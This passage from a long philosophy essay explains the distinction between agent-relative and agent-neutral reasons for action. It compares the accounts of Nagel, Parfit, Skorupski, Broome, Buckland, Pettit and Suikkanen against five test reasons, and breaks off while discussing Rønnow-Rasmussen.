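# Agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons for action: three ways of drawing the distinction, and whether contractualism can use agent-neutral reasons

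## Reasons for action and the cases any account must sort

A reason for action is a consideration that counts in favour of someone's doing something. This wording comes from T. M. Scanlon, and philosophers usually take such considerations to be facts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass one of the guests is a reason to keep quiet. The entry calls each of these a *pro tanto* reason, meaning that it supports the act as far as it goes. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, the person ought not to tell the joke, though the fun is still a reason to tell it. If neither outweighs the other, she may tell the joke or leave it.

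Reasons in this sense are considerations that really favour an act, whatever motivates the person who does it. Suppose a Chancellor introduces a tax on sugary drinks because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her motive, but it is not a reason for a Chancellor to introduce the tax. The fact that the tax would reduce child obesity is a reason to introduce it, even if she never thinks about obesity.

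Moral philosophers also sort reasons into kinds, which is separate from weighing them. Some reasons seem to hold for everyone and others only for a particular person, and either kind can be strong or weak. A promise to bring the salad gives a weak reason, and only to the guest who made it. A stranger's agony gives a powerful reason to anyone who could help. But a parent's reason to look after a sick child is also powerful, and the fact that a passer-by would enjoy a smile gives anyone a weak reason to smile. Knowing which kind a reason belongs to is therefore not enough to decide what to do. Thomas Nagel (1979), in *The Limits of Objectivity*, a set of lectures that contains one of the clearest early statements of the distinction, expressly leaves aside how people get from their reasons to a conclusion about how to act.

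### The rough distinction and five test reasons

The two kinds of reason are usually called *agent-relative* and *agent-neutral*, where the agent is the person who acts. Roughly, a reason is agent-relative if it refers essentially to the person who has it, and agent-neutral if it does not. In Nagel's examples, if everyone has a reason to do what would reduce the amount of wretchedness in the world, that reason is neutral, whereas a reason for everyone to do what would be in their own interest is relative.

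Agent-relative reasons can be universal, though it is easy to think they must be private or peculiar to a few people. Nagel imagines an outcome that is in Jones's interest and contrary to Smith's. Jones has a reason to want it to happen, and Smith has "the same reason" to want it not to happen, because the general claim that everyone has reason to want what is in his own interest covers both men.

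A neutral reason also need not be one that everyone can act on. When a child is drowning in a pond, for example, only the people nearby can help. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) points out that two people may share an aim even if only one of them is in a position to advance it. If that difference were enough to make a reason relative, even the plainest neutral reasons would be relative, so he sets this sense of "relative" aside as irrelevant.

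A fixed set of cases makes it easier to compare accounts of the distinction. Here are five reasons, where "I" stands for whoever is deciding what to do:

- (a) the act would give someone pleasure;
- (b) the act would give me pleasure;
- (c) the drowning child is my daughter;
- (d) I promised to do it;
- (e) the act would be a violent assault.

Reasons (a) and (b) differ only in whose pleasure counts. Suppose two people would equally enjoy the same slice of cake. Under (a), it makes no difference which of them eats it, but (b) gives each a reason to eat it himself. So (a) is neutral and (b) is relative.

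A drowning child gives the father more than one reason to act. A stranger on the bank has an excellent reason to jump in, namely that a child will otherwise die. The child's father has that reason too, but he also has (c), which would favour his own daughter if two children were in the water and he could reach only one. Reason (c) is agent-relative, and so is (d). My promise to return a book gives me a reason to return it but does not in the same way give one to the other people in the library, though they might have some different reason to help me. Nagel lists keeping promises among his examples of agent-relative reasons.

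The remaining case, (e), is a reason against an act. The description of an assault doesn't mention the person who is deciding, so (e) looks at first like (a). Michael Ridge counts it as neutral in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Agent-Neutral vs. Agent-Relative*, but most philosophers treat prohibitions of this type as relative. They see these prohibitions as *constraints*, which are moral bars on doing a kind of act even to prevent more acts of the same kind, and they think that such a bar must give each person a special concern with what he himself does. Matthew Hammerton's *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory* (2017), for instance, lists the rule that each agent must not kill innocent people as plainly relative. The disagreement is about whether a neutral reason has to be a reason to promote something, and (e) is in the set because it raises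 that question.

Hammerton's list also contains a warning against judging by surface grammar. He sets ten moral rules side by side, and two of them are these:

- Each agent must care for her children.
- Each agent must ensure that children are cared for by their parents.

A rule's pronouns don't settle whether it is agent-relative or agent-neutral. The rule that parents should care for their own children and the rule that everyone should aim for parents to look after their children both contain a possessive pronoun. The first is relative, because each parent has her own children to look after, and the second is neutral, because everyone has the same aim. Hammerton counts the rule against killing as relative, although it contains no personal pronoun.

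### Egoism, utilitarianism and the minimum test

Two moral theories are the standard illustrations. Egoism is the view that a person has reason to do something if and only if it would promote their own welfare. On this view, all reasons are like (b), and everyone has such reasons.

In the simplest version of utilitarianism, people ought to do whatever leads to the greatest sum of happiness minus misery. Everyone's happiness counts equally, so utilitarian reasons are like (a).

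Ridge's minimum test, which he calls a litmus test, is that any acceptable account of the distinction should uncontroversially classify egoist reasons as agent-relative and utilitarian reasons as agent-neutral. One of his reasons is that these are probably the most commonly cited examples of each kind. He adds that many philosophers think the distinction captures, more abstractly, what the Victorian moralist Henry Sidgwick called the dualism of practical reason, the conflict between reasons of self-interest and reasons of general benevolence.

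An account must sort the cases "without controversy" because philosophers want the distinction in order to state their disagreements clearly at the outset, including the disagreement about whether egoism is true. The distinction would be no use for this if they had to settle that question before they could say which kind of reasons egoism involves. So the right classification should follow trivially from an account, without a long and disputed argument.

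But this test covers only (a) and (b), so an account could pass it and still get the cases of daughters and promises wrong. Hammerton asks for more. An account should get all the paradigm cases right, avoid taking sides on contested questions in ethics, and rest on a feature that explains why some reasons have a personal element, rather than one chosen only because it fits the list. Other things being equal, it should also be simple. The requirement not to take sides has proved the hardest to meet, and much of the debate over the rival accounts is about which philosophers' views each one excludes.

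### Where the terms come from

Nagel drew the distinction in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), before the present names existed, calling relative reasons "subjective" and neutral ones "objective". Christine Korsgaard explains the older terms by what is good. If the reasons are subjective, so that people each have reason to pursue their own happiness, then Jones's happiness is good for Jones and Smith's is good for Smith. If they are objective, so that anybody's happiness gives everybody a reason, then happiness is good absolutely, and nobody can treat another person's as no concern of theirs. She adds that this explanation obscures an important distinction, so it is best taken as a first approximation.

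In 1942 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad partly anticipated the distinction by contrasting egoism with what he called ethical neutralism, the view that everyone ought to aim at the same state of affairs as an ultimate end. But egoism is only one agent-relative theory among many, and Broad did not draw the general distinction. Hammerton thinks Nagel and Parfit had probably read Broad's passage.

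The names "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral" are Parfit's. Hammerton traces them to *Prudence, Morality, and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Parfit's 1978 British Academy lecture, published in the Academy's proceedings for 1979. Nagel's Oxford lectures of May 1979 support this. In them, he said he would follow Parfit's usage because he now needed "subjective" and "objective", his earlier names for the two kinds of reason, for other purposes. Both kinds count as objective in those lectures, since other people can understand them from the outside. Ridge therefore gives dates that are too late, placing the coinage in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and Nagel's adoption of the terms in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the books through which most readers met them.

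Parfit renamed the two kinds of reason and also applied the distinction to whole moral theories. He explained it in terms of aims: a theory is agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same moral aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different ones.

### What turns on the difference

Self-interest is the most direct case. Parfit argues that if all reasons were neutral, this would be fatal to the view that each person has most reason to do what is best for himself. If each person's reason to promote his own interests were a reason for everyone, Smith would have a reason to promote Jones's interests, and Jones to promote Smith's. Extended to the whole population, this would give each person equal reason to promote the interests of all, which is impartial benevolence. A believer in self-interest therefore has to hold that some reasons are relative. Nagel argued in his 1970 book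 that none are, but he later gave up that argument.

The difference also bears on special ties. David McNaughton and Piers Rawling, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011), consider an attempt to account for a parent's duties in wholly neutral terms, by saying that parental care is valuable and that everyone should promote it. This would mean that a mother ought to neglect her own children whenever doing so would produce more parental care overall, perhaps by getting several other parents to take better care of theirs. Few people think that a mother's duties work like that, since on the ordinary view she has reason to look after her own children in particular.

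Most philosophers think constraints have the same structure. Parfit's example is coercion. If morality gives us the aim of reducing coercion in the world, I should coerce one person when this would stop two others from being coerced. If it instead gives each person the aim of not coercing anyone himself, I should refuse. Parfit remarks that most of us accept claims of this second type. A theory that gives everyone the same aims is therefore far from ordinary moral thought in this respect, even though it sounds natural to say that morality is the same for all.

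All this depends on being able to tell agent-neutral reasons from agent-relative ones, and philosophers draw the distinction in different ways. Nagel and Parfit look to the general principle behind a reason. Philip Pettit asks whether the reason itself can be stated in full without referring back to the person who has it. On another account, which Jonathan Dancy finds in Nagel, the distinction depends on the standpoint from which people can recognise the reason as a reason. Each approach has problems, and Ridge has proposed a repair to the principle-based one.

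The distinction also raises a difficulty for Scanlon's own moral theory, contractualism, on which an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Scanlon lets people reject a principle only for their own reasons, arising from what it would be like for them to live under it. Those look like relative reasons, and philosophers dispute whether a theory built on them has any role for neutral ones.

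## Sorting reasons by the general principle behind them

Nagel's account in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) starts from the idea that reasons are general. If the fact that a phone call would cheer somebody up is a reason for one person to make it, then some principle connects facts of that kind with reasons for anybody, on any occasion. To tell whether a reason is relative or neutral, we therefore have to look at the structure of the principle behind it.

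### Nagel's formula

Nagel gives all these principles the same form, which in symbols is:

∀p ∀A (R(A) → p has reason to promote A)

Here ∀ means "for every" and the arrow means "if … then". The letter p stands for a person and A for an event, where events include acts, outcomes and general conditions such as someone's being in good health. R is a description that an event may fit, such as "will make someone happy", and on Nagel's view R is the reason. So whenever an event fits the description, everybody has a reason to promote it. Nagel calls the reason *prima facie*, which here means much the same as *pro tanto*. He uses "promote" in a wide sense that includes doing an act, so a reason to phone a friend fits the form as well as a reason to bring about world peace.

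In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ridge takes the case of a person who has a reason to phone a friend because the call would make the friend happy. Two different principles could lie behind this reason:

- ∀p ∀A (A will make someone happy → p has reason to promote A)
- ∀p ∀A (A will make p's friend happy → p has reason to promote A)

Both principles favour the call, but they have different implications if a call to a stranger would produce just as much happiness. If the principle is about making someone happy, the friendship is incidental and the caller has just as much reason to phone the stranger. If it is about making p's friend happy, it gives the caller no reason to phone the stranger.

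A reason is agent-relative if p appears to the left of the arrow, inside R, as in "A will make p's friend happy". The reason given by "A will make someone happy" is agent-neutral, because p doesn't appear there. Both principles also end with "p has reason to promote A", but this p does not make a reason relative, because every reason is somebody's reason and every principle of Nagel's form ends this way.

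Nagel calls a p in that position a *free-agent variable*. A variable is free in a phrase if nothing within the phrase fixes whom it stands for. On its own, "A will make p's friend happy" leaves open whose friend is meant. The ∀p at the front of the whole principle applies it to each person in turn, so Smith has reason to make Smith's friends happy and Jones has reason to make Jones's friends happy. The first description uses "someone" instead. In full, it is ∃y (A will make y happy), where ∃ means "there is at least one". The person made happy has a separate variable, y, and need not be the agent.

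A reason is agent-relative if R contains a free p, and agent-neutral if it does not. *The Reasons We Can Share* (Korsgaard 1993) puts the contrast less formally, calling relative reasons "personal property" and neutral ones "common property". The test correctly classifies egoism as agent-relative, since the egoist's R is "A will benefit p", and utilitarianism as agent-neutral, since the utilitarian's R is "A will produce the greatest total happiness".

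Ridge warns that Nagel's formula applies to a basic principle about what people have reason to do, not to the theory that explains why something is a reason. Suppose a philosopher thinks that a fact is a reason for a person only because that person would care about it if fully informed. Her explanation of every reason mentions the person, but she need not hold that all reasons are relative. Her basic principle might still be that everyone has reason to relieve anyone's pain, which is neutral.

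In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel dropped the symbols. He called a reason agent-relative if its general form includes "an essential reference to the person who has it", and agent-neutral if it has a general form without one. Ridge takes "general form" to mean the kind of principle Nagel used in 1970. The word "essential" excludes mentions of the agent that add nothing, since these can always be worked in. For example, "A will make someone happy" could be reworded as "A is something p can do that will make someone happy" without changing the reason.

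The informal wording is less exact, though. Hammerton (2018), in *Distinguishing Agent-Relativity from Agent-Neutrality*, thinks it appears to misclassify the rule that each agent must ensure that children are cared for by their parents. That rule is neutral, but some of the people it binds are parents, and "their parents" can look like a reference back to them. The symbols make this clearer because the parents and the children each get their own letter, and p does not appear. Hammerton believes that other objections defeat the 1970 version as well.

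### Parfit's two versions

Parfit's test for moral theories, as the previous section explained, is whether they give everyone the same aims. Hammerton illustrates it with the rule against killing innocent people, which gives Fred the aim that Fred does not kill and Hema the different aim that Hema does not kill. It would be natural to conclude that neutral aims are about results and relative aims are about conduct. Parfit (1984) shows that this is a mistake by giving four examples:

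| | Concerned with what happens | Concerned with what we do |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent-neutral** | Children do not starve | Children are cared for by their own parents |
| **Agent-relative** | My children do not starve | I care for my children |

The aim that parents look after their own children is about what people do, but everyone could share it. A father's aim that his own children do not starve is relative, even if he doesn't mind who feeds them.

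Some philosophers doubt that every moral rule literally gives people aims. A rule against lying, for instance, might only limit how people may pursue whatever aims they have. Hammerton reports Douglas Portmore's worry that "ultimate aim" is at best a metaphor.

Parfit's other version is about single reasons. He calls a reason agent-relative if it might not be a reason for other people, though it could be. If I have a reason to drive a woman to hospital because she is my friend, you have a reason of the same kind if she is your friend too, but she might not be. An agent-neutral reason must be a reason for anyone in a position to promote the same thing.

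Parfit thought that he and Nagel were drawing the same distinction. This isn't obvious, since Nagel's test concerns a letter in a formula and Parfit's concerns who else has the reason. But Broome (1995), in *Skorupski on agent-neutrality*, has a piece of logic that connects them. If R does not contain p, Nagel's formula is equivalent to this one:

∀A (R(A) → ∀p (p has reason to promote A))

The words "for every person" have moved to the right of the arrow, so everyone has reason to promote any event that fits the description. This is what Parfit requires of a neutral reason. In Nagel's phrase, such reasons pass "across the gap between persons". The move is impossible if p occurs inside R, because ∀p must then come before R to bind that p. In that case, whether I have a reason depends on whether I am the right person, or have the right relation to that person, so the reason is relative on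 Parfit's version as well.

The match also holds in the other direction. Suppose a fact gives me a reason to promote something but gives you none, although you could promote it too. Ridge thinks the only plausible explanation is that the reason refers to me in the way Nagel's relative reasons do.

All of this assumes that every reason is a reason to promote something. Without that assumption, the two versions can give different results, as with the fifth test reason, that an act would be a violent assault. Suppose this is a reason for each person not to commit the assault, but not a reason for anyone to reduce the number of assaults. If we extend Nagel's test to such reasons, this one is neutral, because the description "is a violent assault" contains no p. But it is relative by Parfit's test, because my reason not to assault someone does not guarantee that you have a reason to stop me.

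### Doing and promoting: Skorupski against Broome

The same issue divided two British philosophers in the 1990s. John Skorupski defined neutral reasons with a formula that he took to match Nagel's, but in which people have reasons to *do* acts rather than to promote events. In Nagel's letters it is:

∀p ∀A (R(A) → p has reason to do A)

A now covers only the acts that are open to p. As before, a reason is neutral if R contains no free p.

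Broome objects that Skorupski's definition counts some plainly egoistic reasons as neutral. One example is the reason that an act would benefit whoever does it. An egoist would act on this reason, but its description contains no p, so Skorupski has to call it neutral. According to Broome, Nagel's formula avoids this problem. On that formula, if an act would benefit whoever does it, everyone has a reason to promote that act, including people who would get nothing out of it, so the reason is not egoistic.

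Broome imagines a single chocolate on a table. Anyone present could eat it, and whoever did would benefit. By Skorupski's definition, they all share one neutral reason to do the same act. But only one person can eat the chocolate, so acting on this reason puts them in competition, whereas people who share a neutral reason ought to share an aim. Skorupski could say that my eating it and your eating it are different acts. Broome replies that each act would then be open to only one person, so a reason to do it would apply only to that person and could hardly be neutral. He concludes that no satisfactory definition of neutral reasons can start from reasons to do things.

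Skorupski replied that the objection also applies to Nagel. If Broome may use the description "doing A benefits whoever does it", then Nagel's formula must also handle "promoting A benefits whoever promotes it". That description has no free p either and is just as egoistic, so Nagel's definition would also be too broad. Skorupski added that he didn't know what it was to promote an action. He also denied that Broome's example was an egoist's reason, because an egoist has to establish that an action would benefit *him* before he thinks he has a reason to do it. In *Neutral versus Relative*, Skorupski points out that a utilitarian could accept the same reason without that step, though she would have other fundamental reasons too.

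### Buckland's resolution and reformulation

Jamie Buckland, in *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, traces much of the deadlock to an ambiguity in phrases like "an agent who does it". He imagines a party with one beer left. The claim that drinking it would benefit an agent who drinks it could mean that some particular guest would benefit, or that any guest would. It also matters whether this benefit gives a reason to drink the beer or a reason to promote someone's drinking it.

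Suppose every guest had a reason to drink the beer because one of them, Tom, would benefit from drinking it. That would be a bizarre reason, but not an egoistic one. Buckland compares a child who eats the last slice of cake, which he dislikes, purely to annoy his sister. If instead any guest would benefit, and each therefore has a reason to drink the beer, the egoist will agree, but only because he is one of the guests. Nagel meant that Tom's benefit gives everyone a reason to promote Tom's drinking the beer, for instance by passing him the bottle. None of these is the egoist's own reason. A description of that reason has to say that the beer would benefit p, which makes it relative on both Nagel's formula and Skorupski's.

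This answers the objection that egoistic reasons are wrongly classified as neutral, but I don't think it answers the chocolate example. If eating the chocolate would benefit anyone who ate it, and this gives each person a reason to eat it, the description still contains no p, and these people are still in competition.

According to Buckland, the rest of the dispute arises because Nagel had two sorts of neutral reason in 1970. Some are neutral from the start, such as the utilitarian's reason to give money to charity because it would maximise total utility. These are easy to state as reasons to do something. Others are neutral counterparts of relative reasons. At that time, Nagel held that if I have a reason to drink the beer because it would benefit me, there must also be a neutral reason for anyone to promote my drinking it. This neutral reason can't be a reason for everybody to drink the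 beer, because that would bring us into conflict. Buckland concludes that Broome overgeneralised, since among neutral reasons only the counterparts need the language of promoting. Because Nagel later gave up the argument that required the counterparts, Buckland prefers Skorupski's formula, which states both relative and neutral reasons as reasons to do things.

A referee suggested that even the counterparts could be reasons to do something, namely whatever would promote my drinking the beer. Buckland answers that this does not pick out any particular act. That answer seems weak, because passing me the bottle is a particular act that would promote my drinking the beer. But the suggestion does not help Skorupski much, since a reason to do whatever promotes an event is the same as a reason to promote the event.

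Skorupski changed his own classifications. He first treated the reason not to lie as neutral, because "is a lie" mentions nobody. He later called it relative, on the ground that to lie is to say something one believes to be false, and "one" refers to the agent. He had also derived a neutral reason from the principle that it is wrong to break promises, but in *The Domain of Reasons* (2011) his promise to send a book to Mira gives him a relative reason to send it. These changes point to a problem with the formula, which allows the same duty to count as neutral or relative depending on how a philosopher describes it.

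Buckland's remedy is to count a reference to the agent only if the reason cannot do without it. Compare these pairs:

- That she is *my* child is a reason for me to look after her. If I drop the "my", all that remains is that she is a child, which is no reason for me in particular to look after her. Buckland says the same of my promises and my ambitions.
- That this would be *my* lie is a reason for me not to tell it. If I drop the "my", it would still be a lie, and that is still a reason for me not to tell it. Buckland says the same of my killing an innocent person and my giving to charity.

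Reasons like the first are *object agent-relative* because the agent has a special tie to some object of moral concern, such as a child or a promise. Reasons like the second are only *author agent-relative* because their only link to the agent is that he would be the one acting. The terms come from McNaughton and Rawling, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Reasons for Action* calls their distinction somewhat idiosyncratic. Buckland thinks only object agent-relative reasons are really agent-relative.

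This explains the shifting examples, but it makes reasons not to kill or lie agent-neutral, though most philosophers deny that they are. Buckland argues that the usual classification presupposes a disputed theory of why constraints hold. That may be so, but his own account has similar commitments, since it defines the distinction so that constraints are not agent-relative.

He is also sceptical about Parfit's common aims. He argues that two egoists do share an aim, because each aims to maximise his own utility. This is true if "his own utility" counts as one aim, but then the people around the chocolate also share an aim, because each aims to eat it himself. To recover Parfit's contrast, we have to replace "his own" with the names of the people concerned, as Hammerton does with Fred and Hema. Deciding when to do this amounts to finding the free-agent variable again, so Parfit's test is less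 independent of Nagel's than it looks.

### The test reasons

In Nagel's notation, the description behind reason (a) is "A will give someone pleasure", which doesn't contain p, so the reason is neutral. The description behind (b) is "A will give p pleasure", so that reason is relative. Parfit's versions give the same result. We can all share the aim that people enjoy themselves, and anyone who can give a person pleasure has a reason to do so. But an egoist's reason to please himself need not be a reason for anyone else.

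The father's special reason, (c), corresponds to "A will save p's child". This contains p, so the reason is agent-relative. Replacing "p's child" with his daughter's name, Anna, would remove the p, but the general principle would then be that everybody has reason to promote whatever will save Anna, which gives a stranger the same special reason as her father. His reason is that she is his child, and a principle that covers all parents needs a variable to express this.

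Promises (d) are harder to classify, and much of the argument with Skorupski was about them. Broome describes the ordinary duty to keep promises as "A is the keeping of a promise by p", which makes the reason relative. Without "by p", Nagel's formula gives everyone a reason to see that the promise is kept, which is a different, neutral reason. Skorupski at first left out "by p" and kept "do" in place of "promote". Broome objected that a reason can't be neutral if it applies only to the person who made the promise. All three eventually agree that (d) is relative, Broome because only the promiser has the reason, and Buckland because a promise, like a child, is something the agent has brought into being.

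### The objection from holism

Nagel's formula implies that if a description gives a reason once, it gives one every time. Many philosophers think this is false. In Ridge's phone call example, the fact that a call would please a friend is a reason to make it. But if the friend's pleasure would be purely sadistic, because he would be enjoying some misfortune of the caller's, it is natural to say that his pleasure is no reason to call at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed. *Holism about reasons* is the view that a fact can be a reason for an action in one situation and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another.

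Holists call a fact a *defeater* if it stops another fact from being a reason. In another of Ridge's examples, the fact that an act would please his father is a reason for a son to kiss him on the cheek, but no reason to watch a snuff film. The defeater is the depravity of the pleasure. An *enabler* is a fact that must hold for another fact to be a reason. Some philosophers think being able to do an act is an enabler. If so, the fact that someone can save a drowning child is not part of her reason to save the child, though she would have no such reason if she couldn't.

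The atomist reply, as Ridge calls it, is that the sadistic case may show only that we described the reason badly. On this view, the real reason to call was that the friend would get *innocent* pleasure, and since that is missing in the sadistic case, the principle has no exception there. Atomists can therefore keep Nagel's formula and put "innocent" inside R. Holists answer that the simple description was the natural one, and that people replace it only out of loyalty to exceptionless principles.

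Many holists go on to accept *moral particularism*, the view that morality is not best understood in terms of principles. Dancy, its best-known defender, denies that moral thought depends on having a suitable stock of them. The step from holism to particularism is controversial, and Ridge and Sean McKeever have criticised it. But holism alone is a problem for Nagel. If the sadistic case is a genuine exception, then the principle that everyone has reason to promote whatever will give someone pleasure is false. The reason in the innocent case then has no general form in which to look for a free p, so on his account it is neither relative nor neutral.

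Parfit's version for theories doesn't suit particularists either, because they don't think morality should take the form of a theory that gives people aims. His version for single reasons has the stranger result that, for a holist, every reason is relative. On this version, a reason is neutral only if it is guaranteed to be a reason for everyone who could promote the same end. Suppose a call from either of us would please our friend, but he would enjoy mine innocently and yours only because he likes hearing about your troubles. The fact that a call would please him is then a reason for me to call but not for you, even though you could please him just as easily. A holist thinks something like this could happen with any reason, because another person's situation may always contain a defeater, so no reason is guaranteed to carry over to other people.

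This would make even the utilitarian's reasons agent-relative, so for a holist Parfit's version fails the minimum test. In the two phone calls, you lack my reason because of a defeater on your side, not because of my relation to the friend. Parfit's test also cannot distinguish this from the case where I have a reason because he is *my* friend, which is the case the notion of an agent-relative reason was meant to pick out.

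The objection doesn't depend on holism being true. Atomists can use Nagel's and Parfit's accounts without difficulty, but particularists also distinguish a reason to please somebody from a reason to please oneself, and Dancy himself discusses agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. A definition that only their opponents can use doesn't help state the disagreement between them. Ridge keeps Nagel's variable and attaches it to principles that allow exceptions. Pettit's quicker solution is to set principles aside and examine the statement of the reason itself.

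## Sorting reasons by how they must be stated

In *Universalizability without utilitarianism* (1987), Philip Pettit counts a reason as agent-relative if stating it in full requires "pronominal back-reference to the person for whom it is a reason", and as agent-neutral otherwise. In "Smith should sell the house because it is in his interest", "his" refers back to Smith, who has the reason. Pettit's examples of relative reasons are that a man promised to do something, that doing it is in his interest, and that it would be to his children's advantage.

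The first four test reasons are easy to sort. We can state (a) in full as "it would give someone pleasure", so it is neutral. The others are "it would give him pleasure" (b), "she is his daughter" (c) and "he promised" (d). They would be different reasons without the pronouns, so they are relative. Pettit takes the reason in (d) to be that *he* promised, which already contains the pronoun, so the dispute between Broome and Skorupski over "by p" doesn't arise.

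A pronoun makes a reason relative only if it refers to the person who has the reason. If a stranger helps a lost girl because her parents are looking for her, "her" refers to the girl, so the stranger's reason is neutral. In a later paper, *Non-consequentialism and universalizability*, Pettit adds that a consideration about "my commitments" or "my children" may provide a reason only for the person "my" refers to.

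Pettit's pronoun plays the same role as Nagel's free-agent variable. In "A will make p's friend happy", the letter p refers back to the agent, just as "his" does in "it will make his friend happy". Nagel looks for this reference to the agent in a universal principle, whereas Pettit looks for it only in the reason. "It is in his interest" mentions no other people or occasions, so holists can accept it. Pettit's account therefore seems to do everything that Nagel's does, and more philosophers can use it.

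### The objection from the nature of facts

This way of sorting reasons runs into trouble because one fact can be stated in several ways. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ridge imagines wanting a beer at 6:13 p.m. on January 17, 2005. He could say "a beer now would make me happy", or he could use his initials and say that a beer at that time on that date would make MR happy. Many philosophers think that these sentences state the same fact. If they do, and the reason is simply that fact, then the second sentence states the reason in full without a pronoun. Ridge's reason to have the beer would therefore be agent-neutral, even though it is clearly egoistic.

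The same substitution works on "he promised" and "she is his daughter". Every relative reason becomes neutral, and the account fails the minimum test. Ridge adds that the result is the same if reasons are true propositions or states of affairs instead of facts, as long as none of these is irreducibly first-personal.

An obvious fix is to count names as well as pronouns, so that a reason is relative if we can't state it without referring to the person who has it. Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Normative Reasons and the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy* (2008) uses a definition like this, on which a statement refers essentially to a person if every logically equivalent statement also refers to that person. This makes Ridge's reason relative even when he states it using his initials. But as Rønnow-Rasmussen notices, "y is drowning" then gives y a relative reason and everyone else a neutral one. That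 can't be right for a utilitarian who is drowning, because she would save herself for the same reason that she would save anyone.

### Ways to keep the pronoun

Ridge mentions two views on which Pettit's account would still work. The first is that some facts are irreducibly first-personal. If Ridge lost his memory, he might read that a beer would please Michael Ridge without realising that it would please *him*. If he is missing a further fact, no name can replace the pronoun in stating it. But this view strangely implies that a complete third-person description of the world would leave some facts out. It is simpler to say that he knows the fact but doesn't know that it is about himself. The view also fits badly with Pettit's examples, which are all in the third person. If a friend tells Ridge that the beer would please him, she seems to be stating his reason, yet on this view only he can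 state it.

The second view is that a reason is a fact together with a way of grasping it. Skorupski suggested something like this to Rønnow-Rasmussen in correspondence. On this view there is only one fact about the beer, but Ridge's reason includes thinking of the person it would please as "me". One difficulty is that people have reasons they are unaware of. A father who doesn't recognise his daughter in the water still has a special reason to save her. Defenders can answer that the reason includes a way of thinking that is open to him, whether or not he uses it. They still have to explain why a way of thinking about a fact should count in favour of anything.

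Whether the word "I" can supply a reason is controversial even for self-interest. Guillot and O'Brien (2023), in *Self Matters*, describe a trial in which one of ten participants received a drug and the others a placebo. The drug is then found to carry a very high risk of paralysis. I have a reason to feel sorry for whoever took it, but if I learn that I took it, I react in a different kind of way. Kieran Setiya, in *Selfish Reasons* (2015), denies that the word "I" supplies a reason here. On his view, I can think of someone as "me" because I know her beliefs, posture and intentions without inference. He argues that knowing a person in this special way is no ground for caring more about her.

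Guillot and O'Brien reply that I also *act* as this person, and that someone indifferent to the condition of the person she acts as would not be an agent. Setiya had already objected that this makes me valuable to myself only as a means. They reject this objection too. A woman with one paralysed hand can use it as a tool to press the keys of a keyboard, but she simply types with her healthy hand, without using it as a tool in that sense.

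This dispute makes the second view awkward as a definition. Setiya thinks that people may rationally care more about themselves than about strangers, but he explains this as self-love, which rests on a person's humanity just as love for other people does. If he is right, the first person does not explain the extra concern. It is then unclear whether an ordinary prudent reason is relative, a question that an account of the distinction should settle trivially.

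Jussi Suikkanen's *Reason-Statements as Non-Extensional Contexts* (2012) proposes a third solution, which concerns the phrase "is a reason to" and requires no change to our account of facts. In some sentences, replacing an expression with another for the same thing can turn a truth into a falsehood. Suikkanen's example is "The fastest runner on Earth could run 80 mph", which is true because there could have been a much faster runner. If we replace "the fastest runner on Earth" with "Usain Bolt", the sentence becomes false, although both expressions pick out the same man. Suikkanen thinks that statements about reasons behave in this way. Even if the fact that I promised is the same fact as the fact that certain particles moved in a certain way, it can be true that the first is a reason for me to act and false that the second is.

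He has an independent argument for this, adapted from what philosophers call the slingshot. Suppose that we may always swap expressions that refer to the same thing, and that Ann's toothache is a reason for her to go to the dentist.

1. "Ann has a toothache" is equivalent to a clumsy sentence: "Socrates is the one person who is Socrates and is such that Ann has a toothache". Nobody who understands both could believe only one of them.
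2. The long phrase at the end of that sentence refers to Socrates. If Ben is asleep, "the one person who is Socrates and is such that Ben is asleep" also refers to Socrates, so we may put it in instead.
3. The new sentence is equivalent to "Ben is asleep". So Ben's being asleep is a reason for Ann to go to the dentist.

The conclusion is absurd, and Suikkanen attributes this to the assumption about swapping. He admits that philosophers disagree about whether slingshot arguments work, and that we could also avoid the conclusion by distinguishing facts more finely.

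His proposal is the most economical of the three, because it doesn't add anything to the world. It is convincing for the particles, since nobody would see how their movements could favour keeping a promise, but less convincing for names. "The fact that a beer would make MR happy is a reason for MR to have one" sounds true, and Pettit's account requires it to be false. Suikkanen also leaves open what makes statements about reasons true. If a fact stands in the relation of favouring to an act, it ought to do so however we describe it, so he needs some other explanation of their truth, and he only sketches a few candidates.

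Suikkanen thinks that the objection applies to Nagel as well. Take the principle that anyone has a reason to tell a joke if it would make her friend happy. We can't remove the variable by replacing "it would make her friend happy" with an enormous list of complete descriptions of every situation in which a joke pleases the teller's friend, none of which refers to the agent. Suppose that Smith's joke would please Smith's friend and that Brown's joke would please nobody. That situation is on the list, so the new principle gives Brown, as well as Smith, a reason to tell a joke. To prevent this, the list would have to specify which of them is the agent, which would bring back the variable. A principle about everybody needs the variable to tell people apart, whereas a statement about one person's reason can use that person's name.

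### The worry that every reason refers to its owner

Other philosophers have worried that the account makes every reason relative. Nobody has a reason to do what only someone else can do, so a full statement of any reason might have to say that the person who has it can do the act. Parfit set aside this sense of "relative" as irrelevant.

Rønnow-Rasmussen takes the worry more seriously. His first argument is that every reason is a reason *for* somebody, so something about the fact must explain why it is a reason for that person. If my daughter is drowning, the explanation is that she is mine. But if the fact is only that y is drowning, it doesn't involve me, and he finds it inexplicable that it should be a reason for me. It doesn't help to say that everybody has this reason and that I am one of them. I should save y because y is drowning, and the number of other people with the same reason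 is irrelevant.

Rønnow-Rasmussen also considers whether some reasons might belong to no one in particular. Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested to him the case of an overcrowded boat, in which someone ought to leave but no particular person ought to. Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that this is a reason for there to be someone who leaves, which is hardly a reason for an action.

His second argument is that if I can have a reason to do something only when I am able to do it, then my ability must be part of the fact that is my reason. A full statement of the reason would then always mention me.

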